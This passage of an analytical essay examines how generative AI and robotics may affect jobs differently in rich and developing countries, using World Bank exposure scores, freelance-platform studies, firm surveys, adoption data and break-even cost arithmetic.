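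The report also cites a much larger effect from the Bank's 2025 regional study, *Jobs, AI, and Trade*. Monthly job listings fell by about 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations where AI can readily replace the worker. This is compatible with the 1.6% figure, which compares fairly typical jobs rather than the most vulnerable ones.

A fall of that size could easily go unnoticed in a national average. If the affected occupations accounted for 4.5% of all listings, a 20% fall in them would reduce total listings by only 0.9%. But it is a serious loss of openings for a graduate in Bangalore who has trained for one of those occupations.

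The Bank compared hiring at three groups of firms: local affiliates of multinationals based outside South Asia, suppliers with foreign customers, and local firms with no foreign customers. Hiring slowed most among the globally connected firms. The Bank suggests that multinationals can easily move automated tasks between countries, and that local firms may have been slower to adopt AI. Both explanations are plausible. If slow adoption protected local firms, their workers may lose that protection as AI spreads.

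### Growth in exposed industries

The World Bank contrasts these losses with evidence that exposed work has been growing. In Figure 4.8 of its report, it sorts industries into four groups by exposure to generative AI and tracks each group's share of employment over ten years, using data from between 2012 and 2023. In both rich and developing countries, the share in the least exposed group fell by about four percentage points, while the share in the most exposed group rose by 1 to 2.5 points.

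This is weak evidence about generative AI, since most of the data predate ChatGPT and much of the growth reflects the familiar movement of workers from farming into services. The figure also covers industries, while the exposure scores rate occupations. If a bank opened branches and hired security guards but employed fewer clerks, the figure would show only that banking had grown.

The figure does show how much a reversal would matter. Developing countries have been relying on exposed industries for new jobs, so even a slowdown in those industries would leave them with fewer jobs than they might otherwise have expected.

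AI has also created work. The share of job postings that list AI skills rose quickly after 2023, but in the first half of 2025 it was still more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. In developing countries, software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of these postings in 2024. Software and web developers both belong to classes that the Bank treats as amenable to automation.

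AI can therefore eliminate some jobs in an occupation while creating others. Web developers who can build chatbots may find more work, while those who assemble simple pages may find less. The index gives both groups the same score, so only data on actual hiring can show which effect is larger.

### What firms expect

Employers are optimistic. In its AI survey, the World Bank asked roughly 3,800 firms in six developing countries and 392 in the United States what they expected AI to do to their businesses within three years. Figure 4.13 shows their answers.

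| Expected effect of AI within three years | US firms | Firms in six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the same workforce, slower AI progress | +3% | +2% |
| Output with the same workforce, most likely case | +7% | +11% |
| Output with the same workforce, faster AI progress | +8% | +21% |
| Number of employees | +6% to +7% | +6% to +7% |

Few firms expected to employ fewer people because of AI. Their answers deserve some weight, since managers decide whom to hire and know how many orders they have. But a firm that expects to grow by using AI may do so by winning customers from a competitor, which may have given the same answer. If AI lets a Nairobi design studio take half of a rival's clients, some of the jobs the studio adds will be offset by jobs the rival loses. Managers may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer about planned job cuts.

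US firms in the survey expected AI to add to their workforce, even though US postings for vulnerable occupations had already fallen. Both can be true if firms are hiring more people overall but fewer clerks and junior programmers. Hampole and colleagues found a similar pattern with earlier forms of AI, where growth at the firms that adopted it offset the losses in exposed occupations. The survey had no question about which occupations would grow, so it cannot show whether the exposed ones will shrink.

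### Jobs lost to AI adopted abroad

The evidence so far mostly concerns employers and workers in the same country, but AI adopted in a rich country can also remove work in a poorer one.

Online freelance platforms show this most clearly because clients buy small tasks and can stop buying immediately. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes Freelancer.com, one of the largest, as broadly a market where employers in richer countries hire workers in poorer ones. In 2019, India accounted for 28% of its freelancers, but also 8.5% of its job postings.

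Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, studied a leading global platform where 91% of transactions cross a border. Their data cover more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024. They had a GPT model rate each skill 100 times on how well generative AI could do the work with minimal human help, then averaged the ratings. They compared skills with higher and lower scores before and after ChatGPT's release.

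For a skill with average exposure, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34% and their total value by 43%. Workers in developed countries saw no effect. The number of active workers fell by 35%. Those who stayed had 37% fewer contracts, but the average contract was worth 41% more, so their total earnings did not change significantly. The top 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

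One results table lists a 53% fall in value, but this seems to be a change in logarithms (0.82 × 0.65) that Betai and Chen did not convert to a percentage. It corresponds to a fall of about 41%, close to their main figure.

The 34% figure compares a skill of average exposure with a hypothetical one that AI cannot do at all, but no skill on the platform scores zero. A comparison between real skills is more informative. Proofreading scores 9.1 out of 10 for exposure to AI and genealogy scores 3.1, and the estimate implies that proofreading contracts fell by about 30% relative to genealogy contracts.

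The model also gave some odd scores. It rated MySpace, Google Buzz and the old programming language COBOL among the hardest skills to automate, perhaps because hardly anyone wants that work rather than because AI cannot do it. These are only a few of the 2,700 skills, so they are unlikely to explain a result this large.

Earlier studies of freelancers found smaller losses. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of another platform, Upwork, where writers and others in exposed occupations got 2% fewer jobs per month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release. That study covered a shorter period, when the tools were worse and fewer clients used them. The review also reports that translators completed fewer tasks and earned less than web developers, though some freelancers found new work by offering services that complement AI.

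Freelancers also use AI themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, says they face an "adoption bind" because their clients could use the same tools instead of hiring them. Thirty interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate a problem with sorting jobs into assisted and automated. A copywriter in Dhaka may write twice as fast with ChatGPT and still lose a client who decides to use it instead of hiring a writer.

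Generative AI may also help foreign workers compete. *Levelling the playing field*, from the National University of Singapore, compared freelancers who were native and non-native English speakers. Work declined for both groups, but non-native speakers lost 1.5% fewer jobs, and their total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to native speakers'. They also won larger and longer contracts, probably in part because AI improved their English.

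The Singapore study's finding that non-native speakers lost less than native speakers does not necessarily contradict the finding that only workers in developing countries lost contracts. The findings compare different groups, since a German freelancer, for example, is a non-native speaker in a rich country. The Singapore study also uses native speakers as its baseline, and ChatGPT affected them too, so both groups could have lost a good deal.

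### Whether the losses extend beyond freelancers

Freelance platforms are a small and unusually flexible part of the trade in services. Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar used American data to study that trade more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade in Services*, a World Bank background paper. According to the World Bank, they found that AI had no measurable effect on the offshoring of services. The Bank also cites a 2021 study, from before ChatGPT, which found that AI increased offshoring because firms that became more productive bought more from abroad.

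Both results can be right. A client who wants a product description can use a chatbot right away instead of posting the job. An American bank with a call centre in Manila has a contract that may run for years, and it also has to consider customers' data and regulators. Total services trade also includes industries that generative AI barely affects, such as shipping and tourism, so the total could stay almost unchanged even if outsourced writing fell sharply.

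The freelance evidence is therefore best read as an early sign of what may happen to work that clients can divide into small, separate tasks. Applying the 34% fall to the whole outsourcing industry would be a mistake. American trade data show no effect, but copywriters and translators are such a tiny part of that trade that a fall in their work might not show up.

The South Asian job postings fall between these extremes. They cover ordinary firms rather than freelancers, and hiring slowed most at firms with foreign owners or customers. The 84-country study similarly found larger falls in countries that specialise in digital services. Neither source shows where the decision to automate was made, but together they make it unlikely that the losses are confined to freelance platforms.

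### What this means for a measure that looks at each country alone

The exposure figures remain valid for outsourced work because exposure depends on a job's tasks, whatever the employer's nationality. A call-centre agent in Manila has the same occupation code whether the callers are in the Philippines or the United States, so the method counts the job as a Philippine one exposed to automation in both cases.

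Slow AI adoption at home does not necessarily protect exposed jobs that serve foreign clients, because those clients can adopt the AI instead. For these jobs, adoption in the United States or Britain matters more than adoption at home, so a measure that combined each country's exposure with its own rate of AI adoption would understate the risk in countries that export office work.

Outsourcing employs a small share of workers in India and the Philippines. Betai and Chen put employment in India's outsourcing and IT services at more than four million, which is less than 1% of the country's roughly 600 million workers. In the Philippines, the industry employs 1.3 million people, nearly 3% of the workforce, but produces 7% to 11% of GDP.

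Trade doesn't seem to reverse the ranking of rich and poor countries either. In another background paper for the World Bank, Hagen Kruse and Shu Yu found that jobs that depend on exports also tend to be more exposed to AI in high-income countries. Countries such as Ethiopia and Vietnam, whose export jobs are mostly in farming or manufacturing, have the lowest exposure. The Philippines and India are exceptions, which the average for developing countries obscures.

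## How the gap could change as AI improves and spreads

The 4.5% and 14.2% figures combine task scores from 2025, a cut-off of 0.5 and surveys of workers' occupations, most of them from 2021 to 2023. Both percentages will change if the scores rise or workers change occupation. If AI becomes cheaper or more employers use it, the number of jobs they actually automate could change a great deal, but the percentages will not, because the formula doesn't include cost or adoption.

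### When more occupations become exposed

In figure 4.12 of its report, the World Bank projects exposure through 2035 using employment data from 48 countries, 18 of them high-income. The projections cover total exposure, so they do not show how automation exposure alone would change.

In the moderate scenario, 2.5% of the occupations that are still unexposed become exposed each year. In the advanced scenario, which stands for AI that can also do manual work, the rate is 10%. The World Bank chose both rates as illustrations. Nayyar and colleagues list the scenario columns as the report team's own, added to the ILO's scores. About 26% of occupations are in gradients 1 to 4 today, so the share after ten years is:

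moderate: 1 − 0.74 × 0.975¹⁰ = 43%

advanced: 1 − 0.74 × 0.9¹⁰ = 74%

The World Bank reports the gap between rich and developing countries in each scenario and a rough share for developing countries. Adding the two gives the share for rich countries.

| Scenario for 2035 | Developing countries | High-income countries | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI | 25% | 46% | 21 | 1.8 |
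| Moderate AI, with more office jobs in developing countries | Just over 30% | About 46% | 16 | 1.5 |
| Advanced AI | Over 50% | Over 77% | 27 | At most 1.5 |

The gap is 11 percentage points in 2025 and nearly doubles in the moderate scenario, which the Bank considers the most likely. (The Bank also writes that the share in developing countries is about half the rich countries' one-third, which would make the 2025 gap 16 or 17 points.) The Bank ranked occupations by their current scores, so the next to become exposed are presumably those just below today's threshold, such as lawyers, pharmacists and university teachers, all of whom are more common in rich countries.

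The gap cannot keep widening, because it would be zero if every occupation became exposed. In the advanced scenario, a quarter of occupations remain unexposed, and they employ nearly half of the workers in developing countries. These occupations have the lowest scores and include a lot of farming and building work.

The ranking is an odd way to represent robots because it reflects how much of a job involves text and information. A robot that could lay bricks would affect bricklayers whether or not AI had already reached the jobs ranked above theirs. The advanced scenario is better read as generative AI reaching most occupations in its present order. It is of little use for predicting the effects of a machine that starts with physical work.

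The share of jobs exposed to automation is 9.7 percentage points higher in rich countries than in developing ones. That gap would reverse if robots could do a set of currently unexposed jobs whose share of employment was more than 9.7 points higher in developing countries. Farming easily meets that condition in most low-income countries. Factory work probably does not, because many rich countries employ as large a share of their workers in factories as poorer countries do.

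### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the laboratory's most capable model of this kind. The company tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in a container in the order they were needed on the line. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives the success rate as 96% but notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line.

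Whether 96% is good enough depends on what counts as a success. If a robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time and a container holds ten, only about 66% of containers would be right (0.96¹⁰). If it fills 96% of whole containers correctly, one in 25 would need fixing, and a single worker might manage that for several robots.

The model was less reliable at other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model had never managed the toolbox or the dustpan, so progress is fast, but a 52% success rate at sweeping is still too low for a cleaning job.

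General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, now has them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a separate controller already trained to move the robot.

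Robots still have to learn many of these movements from people. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a test that included inserting a key and spreading peanut butter explains the usual method. Someone operates the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. That effort is worthwhile in a car plant, where a robot handles the same bracket thousands of times, but harder to justify on a one-hectare farm with mixed crops and uneven ground.

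Robots therefore seem likely to reach factories and warehouses well before small farms, and the Mercedes-Benz trials took place in two high-income countries. For some years, physical AI would probably raise exposure more in rich and middle-income countries than in the poorest ones, though this could later reverse. The 4.5% and 14.2% figures cover only generative AI, so none of this would change them unless researchers added robots to the index.

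### Agents and the age of the scores

The scores for office work may already be out of date, because GPT-4 produced the first version of each one before AI agents could work through a long task alone. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows, up from 60% for its predecessor. It also gained about 90 Elo points on a separate test of long office assignments. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer its work to the older model's about 63% of the time, although its presentation had become worse.

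AI is also getting faster. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous model.

Higher scores on a few tasks would be enough to move some occupations from augmentation to automation exposure. If an occupation had ten tasks with a mean score of 0.45, and agents raised two of them from 0.4 to 0.7, the mean would rise by 0.06 to 0.51. That is above the 0.5 threshold, so everyone in the occupation would count as exposed to automation. Systems analysts and accounting associate professionals, both at 0.49, need a rise of only 0.01. Taxi drivers, at 0.28, would need a rise of 0.22, which an agent's ability to fill in spreadsheets would not justify.

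The occupations most likely to move into the automation-exposed group are office jobs, which are more common in rich countries. If these occupations employed 3% of workers in rich countries and 1% in developing ones, their move would raise automation exposure to 17.2% and 5.5%, respectively. The gap would widen from 9.7 to 11.7 percentage points, while the ratio of rich-country to developing-country exposure would stay close to three. If every job in gradients 1 and 2 moved as well, the ratio would fall to 1.6, the same as for total exposure today.

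It is less clear whether the new label fits these jobs. If an agent completes 70% of its assignments, someone has to find and fix the other 30%, which may mean checking everything. The work counts as augmentation because a person still oversees it, but the employer may need far fewer people, as with translators who correct machine drafts. The case for relabeling an occupation becomes strong only when the agent is reliable enough for the employer to stop checking most of its work.

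### The gap in adoption

Use of AI differs between countries much more than exposure does. By April 2025, according to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The data come from web traffic and greatly underestimate use in China. They may also count one person with several devices more than once, especially in rich countries.

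An internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure was three times as high by the Bank's count. If use rose in proportion to exposure, other causes, such as skills, language and the quality of connections, would have to explain the remaining twelvefold difference. The Bank also expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and it attributes one-third of that difference to exposure and two-thirds to adoption.

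The gap in AI use between rich and developing countries is smaller among firms than among individuals. The Bank's survey of the United States and six developing countries shows that the gap among firms depends on their size and what they use AI for.

| Firms using AI | United States | Six developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 5 to 19 workers | 24% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Agents or automated processes, 5 to 19 workers | 14% | 8% | 1.8 |
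| Chatbot, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% | 3.0 |

The gap is widest in the use of agents by the larger firms that employ most payroll clerks and bookkeepers, which is also where it matters most for automation. National income explains only part of the gap. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported using AI about as much as American firms did, while those in Mexico and Thailand, which are richer than Kenya and Nigeria, reported using it less. Management also matters, as firms with above-median management practices across the six developing countries were 17% more likely to have adopted AI.

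A rough calculation shows how adoption changes the comparison. Suppose employers can automate exposed jobs only if they already use agents or automated processes, and that the survey's overall rates of 24% and 10% apply to rich and developing countries in general. The shares of jobs that employers could automate now would be:

rich countries: 14.2% × 0.24 = 3.4%

developing countries: 4.5% × 0.10 = 0.45%

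After accounting for adoption, the share of jobs at risk is 7.6 times as high in rich countries as in developing ones, compared with the published 3.2 times, but the gap is only 3 percentage points. If every employer adopted the technology, the ratio would fall to 3.2 and the gap would grow to 9.7 points. Adoption could reverse the ranking only if employers in developing countries used these tools more than 3.2 times as often as those in rich countries.

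The Bank projects the share of the population using ChatGPT in panel b of figure 4.12. Its baseline assumes that adoption follows an S-shaped curve like the internet's. The gap between rich and developing countries grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035, even though use in developing countries rises more than tenfold. By 2055, use reaches 75% in developing countries and 95% in rich ones.

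In the other scenario, both groups reach 95% in 2055, and the gap in 2035 appears to be 7 points. That figure is hard to reproduce, because a gap that shrank steadily from 24 points in 2025 to zero in 2055 would still be 16 points in 2035. The Bank considers this scenario unlikely.

The projections are also a weak guide to automation, because the traffic data behind them include students who use ChatGPT for homework but may leave out a bank that runs its own software. Nayyar and colleagues add that the data end in May 2025, so the starting point is about 18 months old. The 2026 surveys of firms are a better guide to how soon employers could automate jobs. They suggest that the gap in actual automation will be wider than 3.2 to 1 for some time, and will narrow towards that ratio if adoption in developing countries catches up.

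### Wages and the price of AI

An employer that can automate a task may still find it cheaper to pay a person. Automation saves money when:

a + F/N < (1 − k) × w × t

Here a is the cost of using the AI for one task, F is the cost of setting it up, and N is the number of tasks the employer spreads that setup cost over. A worker paid w per hour would need t hours to do the task, and k is the fraction of those t hours that a person still spends checking the AI's result.

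Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, checking the AI's work takes 15 minutes, the AI costs $1 per task and the set-up cost is $2 per task. The employer spends $3 to save 45 minutes of labour, so automation saves money if the wage is above $4 an hour. A firm that pays $20 an hour saves $12 on each task, while one that pays $2 an hour loses $1.50, even though the AI does the work equally well at both firms.

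AI of a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper very quickly. According to the World Bank, the price of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. But in the example, cutting the price of AI from $1 to 10 cents lowers the break-even wage only from $4 to $2.80. The firm paying $2 still has no reason to automate, because most of the cost of automating comes from other things, such as the time people spend digitising paper records and connecting old software. A small firm also has fewer tasks over which to spread that cost.

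The newest agents also use far more computing per task than a chatbot does to answer a question. R&D World describes a test in which AI agents each had $3,000 for six days of independent research, or $500 a day, and produced papers that reviewers would have rejected. Research is an expensive use of agents, but one day's budget was nearly half the Bank's fiscal year 2026 ceiling for low-income countries, which is $1,135 in annual income per person.

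Price cannot be the only obstacle to AI use, since ChatGPT has a free version and hardly anyone in low-income countries was using it in early 2025. Firms in the Bank's survey gave both lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI.

Low wages should therefore widen the gap in actual automation at first. While the break-even wage lies between wages in poor and rich countries, only employers in rich countries automate, and the gap could reach the full 14.2 points. As the break-even wage falls below pay in poorer countries, employers there automate too and the gap shrinks towards 9.7, but cheaper AI alone would not take it lower.

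Low wages also offer some protection for work sold abroad, such as answering calls for an American bank, because the client compares the price of AI with the price of the outsourcing contract. This protection weakens sooner than it does for local work, because a large client can spread the set-up cost over millions of calls, so the falling price of AI matters much more to it than to a small local firm.

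Physical work is different again because someone has to build, ship and repair the robots. A robot that cost $30,000 and lasted five years would cost $6,000 a year before maintenance. That could be worth paying in Sindelfingen but not on a farm where a labourer earns $1,000 a year. Even if robots could do farm work and exposure became higher in poor countries than in rich ones, job losses might not follow for a long time.

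### From farms to offices

The gap also depends on each country's mix of occupations. As countries grow richer, usually fewer people farm and more work in offices, which raises exposure to automation even if AI does not improve.

The World Bank's scenario with more office jobs assumes that developing countries will have the same mix of occupations as today's rich countries within 40 years, and that they will be a quarter of the way there by 2035. Because each occupation has the same exposure score in every country, the gap in exposure would also shrink by a quarter, from 21 points to 15.75, which matches the Bank's figure of 16.

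The same arithmetic applies to automation exposure. If developing countries gained enough office jobs to close a quarter of the 9.7-point gap by 2035, their exposure would rise by 2.4 points, from 4.5% to 6.9%, and the ratio between rich and developing countries would fall from 3.2 to about 2. At that pace, both groups would be at 14.2% after 40 years.

The scenario's forty-year timeline looks fast. It assumes that changes in occupation alone would add about five points to developing countries' total exposure in a decade. Over a recent ten-year period, the share of employment in those countries' most exposed quarter of industries rose by no more than 2.5 points. The comparison is rough because one figure covers occupations and the other industries, but it suggests that the gap would close more slowly than the Bank assumes. It might hardly close at all if the white-collar bypass that Gmyrek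 and colleagues fear happens.

A country could become richer and its office industries could grow without its exposure to automation rising as it did elsewhere. The World Bank's model of Poland's economy predicts that AI will increase the share of finance, information technology and professional services. It also predicts large shifts in employment, with results that depend on how easily people can move to new tasks. A bank could therefore produce more while employing fewer clerks.

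The occupational mix in rich countries will change as well, and a lower exposure figure could mean that exposed jobs have already been lost. Suppose employers in rich countries eliminate a fifth of their automation-exposed jobs and the workers find jobs in unexposed occupations, such as nursing or building. The next surveys would put automation exposure at 11.4% instead of 14.2%. If the figure for developing countries stayed at 4.5%, the gap would narrow to 6.9 points and rich countries would look safer.
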